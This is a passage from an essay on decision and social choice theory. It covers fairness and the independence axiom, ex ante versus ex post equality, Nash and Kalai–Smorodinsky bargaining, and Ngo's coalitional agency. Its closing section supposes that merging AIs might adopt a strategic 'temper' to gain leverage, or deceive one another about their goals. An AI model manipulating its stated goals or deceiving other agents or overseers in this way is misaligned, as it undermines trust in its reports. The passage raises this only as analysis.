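We can avoid the conflict by denying that the results are equally good. Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 1 to a child getting the present outright and 1.1 to a child getting it after a fair toss. She then prefers the toss and satisfies every axiom. If unfair treatment harms the child who loses out, we can also subtract that harm from the child's utility, and then even a weighted sum will favour the toss.

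In some cases this is the right description. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, apply a similar test to individuals, following the philosopher John Broome. If a person seems to value certainty for its own sake, either the certainty makes them feel better, and the benefit belongs in the utilities, or it doesn't, and the preference is irrational. Similarly, a child may be hurt to learn that the mother never considered them, and that hurt belongs in the utilities. But a defender of Diamond can hold that the toss is fairer even if Ben never finds out how the government decided, in which case there is no hurt feeling to add to the description.

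*Fairness and risk attitudes* points out that it is unclear how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. One problem is that expected utility theory requires preferences over all lotteries, including one that is certain to yield "the older child gets the present after a fair toss". That lottery is impossible, because a toss with a certain result isn't fair. The usual proof of the theory relies on recombining outcomes freely, which can't be done when an outcome's description includes how it came about.

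The couple's case is worse, because their outcomes would have to record the exact probability. "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California" and "Atlanta, after a 10% chance of California" would be different outcomes with different utilities. Once we allow this, the axiom no longer excludes anything. Any agent that gives each lottery a score and chooses the highest maximises expected utility, however strange the scores. We can set the utility of every outcome in a lottery L to the agent's score for L. All the outcomes of L then have the same utility, so the expected utility of L equals its score.

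Independence compares A and B on their own with the same A and B inside a mixture, so it has no content if mixing turns them into different outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem would also lose its support, since its proof sets the value of a coin toss equal to the average value of the same two results without a toss. Someone who wants to keep the axiom and its consequences must therefore limit which differences make two outcomes distinct. The axiom keeps plenty of content under a rule that counts only who ends up with what and any harm they suffer from being passed over. Under that rule, a mother who would toss the coin even if neither child ever knew violates the axiom, and so do Alice and Bob.

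### The great lottery of life

In his 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi also gave an argument that doesn't depend on what rationality requires. He argued that Ann and Ben have already taken part in a lottery, because accidents of birth and personal history determined who would be in which position. Viewed from before that lottery, a rule that gives the good to Ann gives everyone an equal chance of receiving it. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

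One of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random. Hardly anyone would think this fairer than leaving everyone with the genes they were born with. Epstein and Segal agree, but they think the example supports their side. They argue that genes have already been distributed by a natural lottery, so people no longer have equal claims to the best ones, and a second lottery would make things worse. A utilitarian, however, has to be indifferent between reshuffling and leaving things alone. Epstein and Segal make the same point about a government that could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with a sick one, assuming that surgery is free of risk and cost. An agent that maximises the sum of utilities would be indifferent between this policy and leaving the sick person ill.

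These are good replies, but we also need a separate view about which accidents count as fair. Suppose a country must conscript one of two people who differ only in eye colour. Before they are born, a rule of always drafting the one with green eyes is as random as a coin toss. Epstein and Segal's conditions require a toss if society is indifferent between drafting one and drafting the other, but they don't settle whether society is indifferent, or whether the lottery of birth has already given both people their chance.

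Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, summarise an answer from an earlier paper that addresses Harsanyi's argument more directly. They separate two kinds of uncertainty that Harsanyi's impartial observer faces. An identity lottery determines which member of society the observer will be, and an outcome lottery determines what will happen to everyone. Harsanyi's axioms treat the two in the same way, so the observer ranks policies by

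V = z₁U₁ + … + zₙUₙ,

where zᵢ is the chance of being person i and Uᵢ is that person's expected utility from the outcome lottery. In Diamond's example, the outright gift gives the observer a 1/2 chance of being Ann, who is certain to win, and the toss gives whoever the observer turns out to be a 1/2 chance of winning. V is 1/2 in both cases, which is Harsanyi's point.

Grant and colleagues apply independence only to mixtures of identity lotteries, with the outcome lottery held fixed. Given a further condition that the range of preferences is rich enough, the observer's ranking takes the form

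V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where each φᵢ is an increasing function that need not be a straight line. If φ is the square root for both people, the outright gift is worth 1/2 × √1 + 1/2 × √0 = 0.5, and the toss is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. The observer now prefers the toss. Mongin and Pivato report that Grant and colleagues derive curves of this shape from a preference for facing outcome lotteries over identity lotteries.

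Harsanyi's reply therefore assumes that a chance of being the person who wins is just as good as a chance of winning. One reason to doubt this is that a coin toss gives Ben, the actual person, a chance of getting the good. If the government simply gives the good to Ann, Ben never has a chance, and it is little consolation that an imaginary observer might have turned out to be Ann. This objection doesn't prove that the toss is better, because φ can still be linear, but it does show that impartiality alone doesn't commit us to indifference between tossing the coin and giving the good to Ann.

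### Equal chances or equal results

Diamond, Garrabrant, and Grant and colleagues all defend equality of chances, but a fair coin doesn't make the *results* more equal. Grant and colleagues acknowledge an objection of this kind by the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Suppose two people can either toss a coin for an indivisible good or each take a consolation prize that they value exactly as much as an even chance of the good. The observer above is indifferent between these options because each person's expected utility is the same in both. But the toss always leaves one person with the good and the other with nothing, so someone who cares about equal results would choose the consolation prizes.

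The distinction between ex ante and ex post applies to equality as well as to unanimity. An ex ante egalitarian first calculates each person's expected utility and then looks at how equal the expectations are. An ex post egalitarian first looks at how equal each possible result is and then averages these judgements. Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico a pair of prospects that the two approaches rank in opposite ways. A fair coin decides between the columns:

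| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady prospect, Ann | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steady prospect, Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky prospect, Ann | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Risky prospect, Ben | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The risky prospect gives Ann and Ben equal expectations, so it is better ex ante. But it leaves them 4 units apart however the coin lands, while the steady prospect leaves them only 2 apart, so the steady prospect is better ex post. The total is 4 in every case, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. A common way to give extra weight to the worse off is to add the square roots of people's utilities. If we do this with expected utilities, the steady prospect scores 2.73 and the risky one 2.83. If we do it for each outcome and then average, the steady prospect still scores 2.73, but the risky one scores 2.

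A policy can even make people's utilities less equal in every possible outcome while making their expected utilities more equal. In another of Adler and Sanchirico's examples, there are two equally likely states of the world. Two people start with utilities of 40 and 60 in the first state and 80 and 20 in the second. A policy changes these to 20 and 80 in the first state and 90 and 10 in the second, which widens the gap in both. But the first person's expected utility falls from 60 to 55 and the second's rises from 40 to 45, so the gap between their expected utilities halves.

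Only the ex ante approach conflicts with independence. An ex post egalitarian assigns each outcome a number and averages the numbers, as an expected utility maximiser does. If Alice and Bob multiplied their utilities for each city and then took the average, they would prefer Boston to Atlanta whatever the chance of a job in California. They violate the axiom because they instead average each person's utilities first and then multiply the averages.

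Adler and Sanchirico explain why an ex ante egalitarian must violate independence. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, we take a unit of utility from Ann and give it to Ben. This makes their expectations more equal only if Ann's was higher to begin with, which depends partly on what happens if the coin lands tails. The value of a change in one state therefore depends on the other states, which independence rules out.

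The ex post approach has its own drawback, which is that it can reject a policy everyone prefers. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, one policy gives Janet and John 400 units of utility each. The other gives 900 to one of them and nothing to the other, with equal chances. Each expects 450 from the gamble, so both prefer it. An ex post egalitarian who adds the square roots of their utilities scores the gamble at 30 and the safe policy at 40, and so chooses the safe policy. Adler and Sanchirico show that any ex post egalitarian whose ranking is continuous will overrule a unanimous preference in some case, even when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

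Adler and Sanchirico would give up the ex ante Pareto principle. Their view typically calls for spending more on dangers such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which put everyone at a small risk but do terrible harm to the few they strike. They find it awkward that the ex ante approach requires individuals, but not society, to satisfy independence. This seems less awkward if the reason for giving up independence is fairness between people, because a single person choosing for themselves usually has no competing claims to balance. Garrabrant can't use this defence so easily, since he thinks that one person's various preferences can also have claims on each other.

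Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a rule that keeps independence and overrules people less often. It replaces each result with the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels. With square roots, 900 for Janet and nothing for John is as good as 225 each, so the gamble is worth 225 and the safe policy 400. Now suppose that the gamble gives equal chances of both getting 900 and both getting nothing. Fleurbaey's rule values this gamble at 450 and ranks it above the safe policy, as Janet and John both would. The simple average of square roots still ranks it below, at 30 against 40, although there is no inequality to prevent. But Fleurbaey's rule ranks Diamond's toss and the outright gift as equal, so it does not answer Diamond's objection.

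Other compromises do respect Diamond's view that the toss is better than the outright gift, but they violate independence. Mongin and Pivato describe one by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which takes several sets of weights on people and states and scores each policy by its lowest weighted average. In Mongin and Pivato's example, the gift scores 0.3 and the toss 0.4. A policy that gives both people half a unit for certain scores 0.5, as does one that gives both a full unit on heads and nothing on tails, which fits the ex post view that equal results are better still. However, the scores depend on the choice of weights, for which Mongin and Pivato find no clear interpretation.

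If members must agree to create a combined agent, they can judge it only by what they expect to get. Janet and John could take the gamble themselves and expect 450 each. An agent that protected them from unequal results would leave them with 400, so neither would have a reason to hand over the decision. An agent that depends on consent is therefore under pressure to respect its members' expectations, and if it also wants to be fair between them, it must break independence. A mother or a government that doesn't need everyone's agreement can more easily keep the axiom and insist on equal results.

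## Nash bargaining and other fair rules compared on one example

When members must agree to create a combined agent, they face what economists call a bargaining problem. The problem consists of the combinations of utilities the members could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each member gets if the talks fail. A bargaining rule selects one of these combinations as the deal.

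Suppose Ann and Ben have three options:

| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 5 |
| z | 7 | 2.5 |

They can also agree on any lottery over the three, and each gets 0 if they reach no agreement.

### Five procedures

- The plain sum, a weighted-sum rule with equal weights, adds up the two utilities. x scores 10, z scores 9.5 and y scores 5.
- The Nash product multiplies the members' expected gains over the disagreement point. z scores 7 × 2.5 = 17.5, while x and y score 0. A lottery that gives y with probability t and z otherwise scores 17.5 × (1 − t²), and mixing in some x lowers the score too, so z is best on its own.
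- The rescaled sum puts each member's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them. Here that means dividing Ann's by 10 and Ben's by 5. x and y then score 1 each, and z scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both members the same fraction of the most they could hope for, and makes this fraction as large as possible. z gives Ann 70% of her best result and Ben 50% of his, so the rule shifts some probability from z to y until both expect 58%.
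- Maximin makes the expected utility of the worse-off member as high as possible. It shifts even more probability to y, until Ann and Ben expect the same amount.

| Rule | Choice | Ann expects | Ben expects | Choice if z is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | x | 10 | 0 | x |
| Nash product | z | 7 | 2.5 | Even toss between x and y |
| Rescaled sum | z | 7 | 2.5 | x, y or any lottery between them |
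| Kalai–Smorodinsky | z with chance 5/6, y with 1/6 | 5.83 | 2.92 | Even toss between x and y |
| Maximin | z with chance 0.53, y with 0.47 | 3.68 | 3.68 | x with chance 1/3, y with 2/3 |

The last column matters for independence. With all three options available, the Nash product selects a sure outcome, and the choice doesn't look odd. Without z, it favours a coin toss over either of its possible results.

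Two of the rules depend on the units of utility. If we double Ben's numbers, the plain sum switches from x to z and maximin switches to the Kalai–Smorodinsky mixture. The other three rules give the same answer in any units.

### The conditions behind the rules

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. In the version given by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, there are four:

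- Pareto optimality: no other deal is better for one member and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both members get the same.
- Scale invariance: the choice of units and zero points makes no difference.
- Contraction independence (Nash's "irrelevant alternatives" condition): the chosen deal remains the choice if other options disappear.

The proof can be applied to the example. By scale invariance, we can divide Ann's utilities by 7 and Ben's by 2.5, which turns z into (1, 1), x into (1.43, 0) and y into (0, 2). The two utilities now add up to at most 2 for every option and lottery. If Ann and Ben could instead divide 2 units in any way they liked, the problem would be symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they would take 1 each. This larger problem contains every option in the real one, and the real one still includes (1,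 1), so by contraction independence the choice remains (1, 1), which is z.

After the rescaling, z also ties with y for the highest plain sum. The Nash deal always maximises some weighted sum, with each member's weight equal to one divided by that member's gain. These weights depend on the deal itself, so nobody can write them down in advance, and they change from problem to problem. Harsanyi's theorem, however, requires one set of weights for all lotteries.

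Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition: a member should not end up worse off when new options appear and the other member's best possible result stays the same. The Nash product violates this condition. In one example, each member could get at most 1, and the best compromise, which the Nash product selects, gives Ann 1/2 and Ben 1. If an option that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.7 is added, the Nash product selects that instead, and Ben loses 0.3 because the pair's opportunities have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 2/3 before the change and about 0.81 after it.

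Steinerberger (2026) shows in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* that the two rules are furthest apart on the first of these two problems. He thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives no weight to Ben's advantage there, while the Nash product may give it too much. He mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea of equal relative gains to machine learning.

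Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show that the plain sum and maximin share four conditions and differ in only one. Their example has two researchers, Jeremy and John, who can work in a laboratory or a café. Suppose the laboratory is worth 2 to each of them in any weather, while the café is worth 10 to Jeremy and 1 to John in sunshine, and the reverse in rain. Maximin favours the laboratory if they know it will be sunny, and also if they know it will rain. But if sun and rain are equally likely, the café's expected value is 5.5 for each of them, and maximin favours the café.

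The plain sum never reverses in this way. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos characterise it using a condition close to independence: an option chosen in both kinds of weather is also chosen under any forecast. For maximin, they replace the forecast with a worst case in which each person gets the lower of their two utilities. The café is then worth 1 to each person and the laboratory is worth 2, so the laboratory is chosen under every forecast.

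### Why rules that favour equal expectations prefer mixing

The coin toss in the table's last column illustrates a general fact. Suppose a combined agent ranks lotteries by a function W of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Let W be symmetric, so swapping the two numbers doesn't change its value, and strictly concave, so W of an average is greater than the average of the Ws.

1. Take a lottery A that gives Ann and Ben expected utilities of a and b, where a and b differ, and a lottery B that gives them b and a.

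2. By symmetry, W(a, b) = W(b, a), so the agent is indifferent between A and B.

3. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each member (a + b)/2, because expected utilities average out when we mix lotteries.

4. By strict concavity, W((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) is greater than ½W(a, b) + ½W(b, a), which equals W(a, b).

So the agent strictly prefers the toss to A and to B, which no expected utility maximiser can do. With more than two members, B can swap the utilities of any two members and leave the others' utilities unchanged.

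The logarithm of the Nash product is strictly concave, although the product itself isn't concave. When both gains are positive, the two rank lotteries in the same order. If A gives one member nothing, the toss still ranks higher, since its product is positive and A's is 0. Maximin isn't strictly concave either, but the conclusion holds because (a + b)/2 is greater than the smaller of a and b. For the plain sum, the two sides in step 4 are equal, so there is no preference for mixing.

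These results depend on taking expectations first and then applying W. As with Alice and Bob, multiplying the utilities in each outcome and then averaging the products would satisfy independence. It would also select z in the original problem.

But like other ex post rules, it can overrule both members. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose between an even toss over x and y, which gives them 5 and 2.5 in expectation, and an option w that gives them 4 and 2 for certain. Both prefer the toss. The product of their expectations is also higher for the toss, at 12.5 compared with 8 for w. But the expectation of the product is 0 for the toss, since one of them gets nothing either way, and 8 for w. An agent that maximized the expectation of the product would therefore choose w against both their preferences.

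### Picking a deal and ranking all the options

The independence axiom restricts preferences, which rank every lottery against every other, but a bargaining rule only has to pick a deal. This leaves some room to defend fair rules. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between x and y may toss a coin to choose, and someone who sees only the toss can't tell whether the agent is indifferent or prefers mixing. One could also hold that the Nash product is a procedure, like a voting system, and doesn't describe any joint preference of Ann and Ben.

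Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, close part of this gap by asking for the complete list of best lotteries. An arbitrator who is indifferent between x, y and the toss has all three on the list. They then prove that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can come from preferences that satisfy the axioms:

Suppose Ann and Ben both want an item that only one of them can have, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Both rules select only lotteries that give each of them 1/2, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer a fair coin toss to giving the item to either person outright. This is a preference for mixing, which independence rules out.

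The proof assumes only independence, symmetry and Pareto optimality, so it covers many other rules. It also concerns a single bargaining problem, so it applies even to an arbitrator who can adopt new preferences for each problem.

One could deny that the arbitrator has preferences at all. This is plausible if the arbitrator is a court-appointed mediator who settles one dispute, but less so if it is a combined agent that keeps acting on its members' behalf. Such an agent will repeatedly choose between sure things and lotteries, and in expected utility theory a preference is just a consistent pattern in those choices.

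### Rescaled sums and their price

Peitler and Schlag want a rule that satisfies the four axioms, adopts any preference that no member opposes, and treats members alike. By Harsanyi's theorem, such a rule must be a weighted sum, which leaves only the weights to choose. They also consider two conditions from Arrow's work. The first, called "irrelevant alternatives", is that members' views of options that aren't on the menu must not matter. The second is that removing options from the menu must not change the ranking of those that remain. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions.

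Each of their two theorems keeps one of Arrow's conditions in full and weakens the other, so that it covers only "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set of others if every member is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. In effect, adding it gives nobody a new best or worst result. With n members and at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives, the theorems are as follows:

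- If what lies outside the menu must not matter, the only rule left is the sum of utilities rescaled so that each member's worst option *on the menu* is 0 and their best is 1.
- If the menu must not matter, the only rule left is the same sum with each member's scale running over *all possible alternatives*, whether or not they are available.

Both rules satisfy independence on any given menu, but each has another flaw. The first rule's choice can change when an option nobody would choose is added to the menu. Suppose we add an option v that is worth −90 to Ann and 0 to Ben. Nobody would choose v, because z is better for both. But Ann's scale now runs from −90 to 10, so x, y and z are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.97 to her, and the totals are 1, 1.9 and 1.47. The rule switches from z to y. Someone could therefore help Ben by adding an option that is terrible for Ann. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024)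 notes that Arrow recognized in 1951 that options that are worse for everyone can affect rescaled sums.

For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag leave out every option that some member likes less than disagreement. This removes v but doesn't solve the problem, because a new option worth 15 to Ann and nothing to Ben would be allowed and would still move y ahead of z, by 1 to 0.97.

The second rule avoids this, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce. Four healthy children and one with a fatal illness can either have 1,000 toys each and a cure for the fifth child, or 1,001 toys for each healthy child and no cure. If these are the only two options, the first rule gives every child a 1 for their favourite and a 0 for the other, so the extra toys win by four to one. If we also count it as possible that any of the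 healthy children could have been the one to die, one extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and the second rule chooses the cure.

Rescaling can also change ordinary policy advice. In another of their examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, or $30 to everyone if the law requires a single price. The single price raises total consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid beyond the price) from $71,250 to $82,500. But if each group's surplus is rescaled so that a price of zero counts as 1, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the two groups are equally large, the rescaled sum is higher with separate prices.

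Peitler and Schlag recommend the first rule for bargaining and the second for public policy, where a government makes a series of decisions that should be consistent with each other. They also warn that a planner who is free to choose the context can justify almost anything. This is a serious weakness because the choice of context can matter more than anything within it, even though the axioms hold within each context.

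### Can an arbitrator be rational and still toss a coin?

In a companion paper, *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) derives the rescaled sum for bargaining from less than the full set of axioms. His only assumption about lotteries is that randomising neither helps nor hurts. A deal that is among the best when lotteries aren't available is still among the best when they are, and any lottery between two best deals is also best. He also assumes Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, and contraction independence restricted to cases where every member's best possible result stays the same.

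The proof works much like Nash's. After rescaling, x is (1, 0), y is (0, 1) and z is (0.7, 0.5). We start with a larger, symmetric problem in which the only efficient deals are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). By symmetry, both are best. If we now allow lotteries, both deals stay best, and so are all the lotteries between them. These lotteries are the points between the two deals whose coordinates add up to 1.2, and z is one of them. When we shrink the problem back to Ann and Ben's real options, each member's best result is still 1 and z is the only one of the best deals still available, so z is the choice.

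Peitler concedes that a coin toss seems attractive when two people want the same item. He thinks much of the attraction comes from things the theory should set aside: people may enjoy a fair procedure, a toss is a natural way to break ties, and it stops a biased arbitrator from picking a favourite. To remove all three, he imagines an unbiased arbitrator, two people who care only about who gets the item, and a device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives it to one of them at random. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the arbitrator should use the device rather than hand the item to one of them whenever c is below 1, even if the chance of destroying it is 99%.

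This is a strong objection to those two rules and to maximin, but a weaker one to a preference for mixing in general. Epstein and Segal's score of m² − Kv also favours a fair toss, but the arbitrator would accept at most a 29% risk of losing the item when K is 1/2, and less when K is smaller. The Nash product accepts greater risk because it gives no value to a deal that leaves one member with nothing. Still, anyone who defends coin tosses has to accept some risk of losing the item, since a preference that disappeared at the slightest risk would only break ties.

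The rescaled sum can also produce a very unequal result. Suppose Ann and Ben could choose x, y or an option that gives Ann 10 and Ben 0.05. The rescaled sum is 1.01 for the new option and 1 for the others, so Ann gets her best result and Ben gets 1% of his. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, both would expect about half of their best results. Steinerberger shows that the gap between the rescaled sum and these rules is largest in the limit of such problems. He compares Ann to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it, though Ann needs only a small advantage.

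A rescaled sum also doesn't guarantee that everyone will agree. If Ben could get 3 without any agreement, rescaling over x, y and z would still select z, which gives him 2.5, so he would reject it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents with different goals, argues for bargaining rules that select a deal directly.

### Does a strong fallback deserve a reward?

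Bargaining rules secure consent by measuring gains from the disagreement point, and this may be their greatest weakness as rules of fairness. Suppose Ann could get 5 on her own and Ben still 0. The Nash rule now maximizes (Ann's utility − 5) × Ben's utility, so it picks z with probability 5/6 and x with probability 1/6. Ann's expected utility rises from 7 to 7.5 and Ben's falls from 2.5 to 2.08. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule favors Ann further, giving her 7.82 and Ben 1.81. The available options haven't changed, so Ann gains only because she would do better than before without a deal.

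Whether this is fair depends on where the 5 comes from. Ann may have saved for years, or she may be able to take something that Ben needs. The rules register only the number. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite argued in 1954 that many questions of distributive justice have the same structure as Nash's problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* recounts. His example has two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who want to play their instruments at the same hours. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later gave the story these utilities:

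| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

At the Nash solution, Luke gets 1/14 of the time and Matthew gets 13/14, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. This assumes that both will play if they can't agree. If disagreement meant silence instead, the same formula would give Luke 13/42, or about 31%. The threat of noise reduces his share by more than three quarters because he hates the noise more than Matthew does.

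A cautious attitude to risk has a similar effect. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both are neutral about risk, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules set the tariff at 0.5. If the country becomes more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule sets it at 0.33, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at 0.38, and the rescaled sum at 0.25. Caution doesn't seem like a good reason to give the country less, and each side has a reason to pretend to be less cautious than it is.

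This would not have troubled Nash if he only wanted to predict what two rational people will agree on. He presented symmetry as a matter of equal bargaining skill, although he also spoke of "fair bargains". The economist Ken Binmore later wrote that people misunderstand Nash's axioms when they read them as criteria for fair arbitration, and that other solutions suit that purpose better.

Mariotti (1999), in *Fair Bargains*, accepts Binmore's point about the axioms but defends the Nash solution. He considers an arbitrator who believes that one person's utility can be compared with another's but doesn't know the exchange rate. He argues that this arbitrator should at least avoid a deal if another would give more both to whoever ends up better off and to whoever ends up worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky deal in the original example can fail this test. Suppose one unit of Ben's utility is worth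 2.35 of Ann's. In Ann's units, that deal gives Ann 5.83 and Ben 6.85, while z gives Ann 7 and Ben 5.88. Both the higher and the lower of the two utilities are larger under z. Mariotti proves that among rules that don't depend on the units of utility, only the Nash product passes this test in every problem and at every exchange rate.

This is the best argument for the Nash product as a fair rule, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the disagreement point. Mariotti applies the test to gains over that point, so the test guarantees an impartial division of the gains but takes the point itself as given. Luke could accept every step of the argument and still object that Matthew's noise should not have set the disagreement point.

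A designer who doesn't need the members' consent can choose a fairer disagreement point, such as an equal chance for each member to decide alone. The combined agent would still prefer mixing, because the proof above works from any fixed disagreement point. But the rule's fairness would then depend largely on the designer's judgement about that point, much as the fairness of a weighted sum depends on a judgement about the weights. If the disagreement point only reflects who can do more damage, the combined agent gives up the independence axiom in exchange for an even split of gains measured from a threat.

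## The case for a coalition with no single utility function

The rules in the last section combine members' utilities into one number, such as their sum, product or minimum. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a combined agent may have no such number. In this view, which he calls "coalitional agency", the combined agent is a coalition whose members keep their own goals and act together under agreed procedures. Economists have developed a related idea that keeps the independence axiom and gives up completeness instead.

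### Dividing a cake

Ngo's main example has two expected utility maximisers, whom we can again call Ann and Ben. Each cares only about cake, and their utilities are proportional to how much of it they get. Suppose they form an agent that maximises a weighted sum. If Ann gets a share c of the cake, the sum is a × c + b × (1 − c), where a and b are the weights. This is a straight line in c, which leaves three possibilities:

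- Ann's weight is larger, and she gets all the cake.
- Ben's weight is larger, and he gets all the cake.
- The weights are equal, and the agent is indifferent between all divisions, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

Ben would refuse the first arrangement, Ann would refuse the second, and neither could rely on the third. They could toss a coin between the first two, but an agent that preferred the toss would violate independence. The loser of the toss would also have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that nothing protects Ann's and Ben's separate interests once they have merged.

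One commenter objected that agents with these utilities should be happy to gamble. Suppose they have a budget of 12, and a cake will cost 1 for one agent and 3 for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the budget, each gets either 6 cakes or 2, and expects 4. An agent that maximises the equally weighted sum spends everything on whoever gets the lower price, so each expects 6. The commenter added that the all-or-nothing result disappears if extra cake matters less the more one has. For example, if utility is the square root of one's share, equal weights lead to an even split.

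Ngo agreed, but replied that such a deal fails once conditions are even slightly less than ideal. Each side has a reason to misstate what its cake costs, and whoever's cake turns out to be expensive has a reason to leave. Ann's friends could also offer the coalition a discount on cakes that only Ann may eat, which would divert Ben's money to her.

Any group that cannot bind its members faces these difficulties, whether or not it uses weighted sums. The loser of a fair coin toss has the same reason to leave, and members can also lie to an agent that maximises the Nash product. The cake example therefore gives members a reason to care about enforcement and honesty, but only a weaker reason to expect violations of independence.

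### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo answers that members should adopt an incentive-compatible procedure, one in which each member does best by being honest. A weighted sum of reported utilities is not incentive-compatible. In the last section's example, option x was worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, y 0 and 5, and z 7 and 2.5. The plain sum selects x, but if Ben triples his reported numbers, it selects y, his favourite.

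The best-known alternative is for one person to cut the cake and the other to choose a piece. Neither has to report anything, and each can guarantee themselves a piece they consider worth at least half the cake. A cutter who knows the other's tastes can sometimes do better by cutting unevenly. Other simple procedures are to give each member sole control over one type of decision, pick a member at random to decide, or hold a vote.

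Ngo proposes that members bargain over which procedure to use, perhaps by Nash bargaining, instead of bargaining over outcomes. They cannot foresee every situation they will face, but a procedure still works in situations that nobody considered. He suggests different procedures for different tasks:

- Prediction markets combine members' beliefs. In support, Ngo cites a result by Andrew Critch in which members who disagree about the future let influence shift to whoever predicts better.
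- Auctions decide who carries out a plan. Members bid for the right to act and to receive the resulting reward, so they have little reason to exaggerate what their plan will achieve.
- Votes settle which goals to pursue, since no later event will show which goals were correct.

Ngo bases the votes on *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021). Newberry and Ord model a person who is unsure which moral theory is true as a parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Under their preferred voting rule, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, as if one ballot were drawn at random.

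This rule encourages compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben control half the votes each. If both vote for their favourites, the result is an even toss between x and y, from which Ann expects 5 and Ben 2.5. If they agree to cast 90% of the votes for z and 10% for y, Ann expects 6.3 and Ben 2.75. But Ngo notes that members who expect to negotiate have a reason to start from extreme positions, so that they can get something in return for moderating them.

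The random ballot also shows how such a coalition departs from expected utility theory. Suppose only x and y are available, and we improve x slightly for both members. Ben still prefers y, so the ballot is still an even toss. An expected utility maximiser that was indifferent between x and y, and that respected unanimity, would now choose the improved x outright. Indifference therefore can't explain the toss. The coalition may prefer mixing, which violates independence, or it may be unable to rank x and y, which violates completeness.

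### Could the members simply merge?

Another commenter argued that competent agents will end up with a weighted sum anyway. Two AIs that merge should want a Pareto optimal deal. If lotteries are allowed, every such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so they can build a successor that maximises that sum. Where many deals tie, as in the cake example, they can toss a coin before they merge, as in the paperclips and staples example. The commenter expects ties to be unusual among agents with realistic preferences.

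Ngo replied that members usually can't build any agent they like, and have to work with the agents that already exist. For example, a married couple who divide up their responsibilities will sometimes decide things without consulting each other, and their choices won't always fit together. In theory, both could do better if one spouse made every decision and gave due weight to the other's wishes. But the other spouse would have no guarantee that their wishes would be given due weight, and so will want to keep some power even if that is less efficient. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy for the same reason.

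One proposed solution is for two AIs to jointly supervise the construction of their successor, check its code and then hand over their resources. Ngo thinks this works only if the AIs' goals are written explicitly in their code, not if the AIs are neural networks that nobody can interpret. Even explicit goals can be manipulated. An AI that gets very angry without cake has a stronger claim to cake, so an AI may benefit from acquiring such a temper before the merger. The proposer suggested that a superintelligent AI could infer the other's original goals from records of its training. Ngo doubted this, since an equally intelligent opponent would put as much effort into deception.

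This disagreement depends mostly on the empirical question of whether advanced agents can inspect and bind one another. If they can, merging into one maximiser is attractive. Otherwise, they have good reason to keep separate powers, and their joint behaviour may then fit no utility function.

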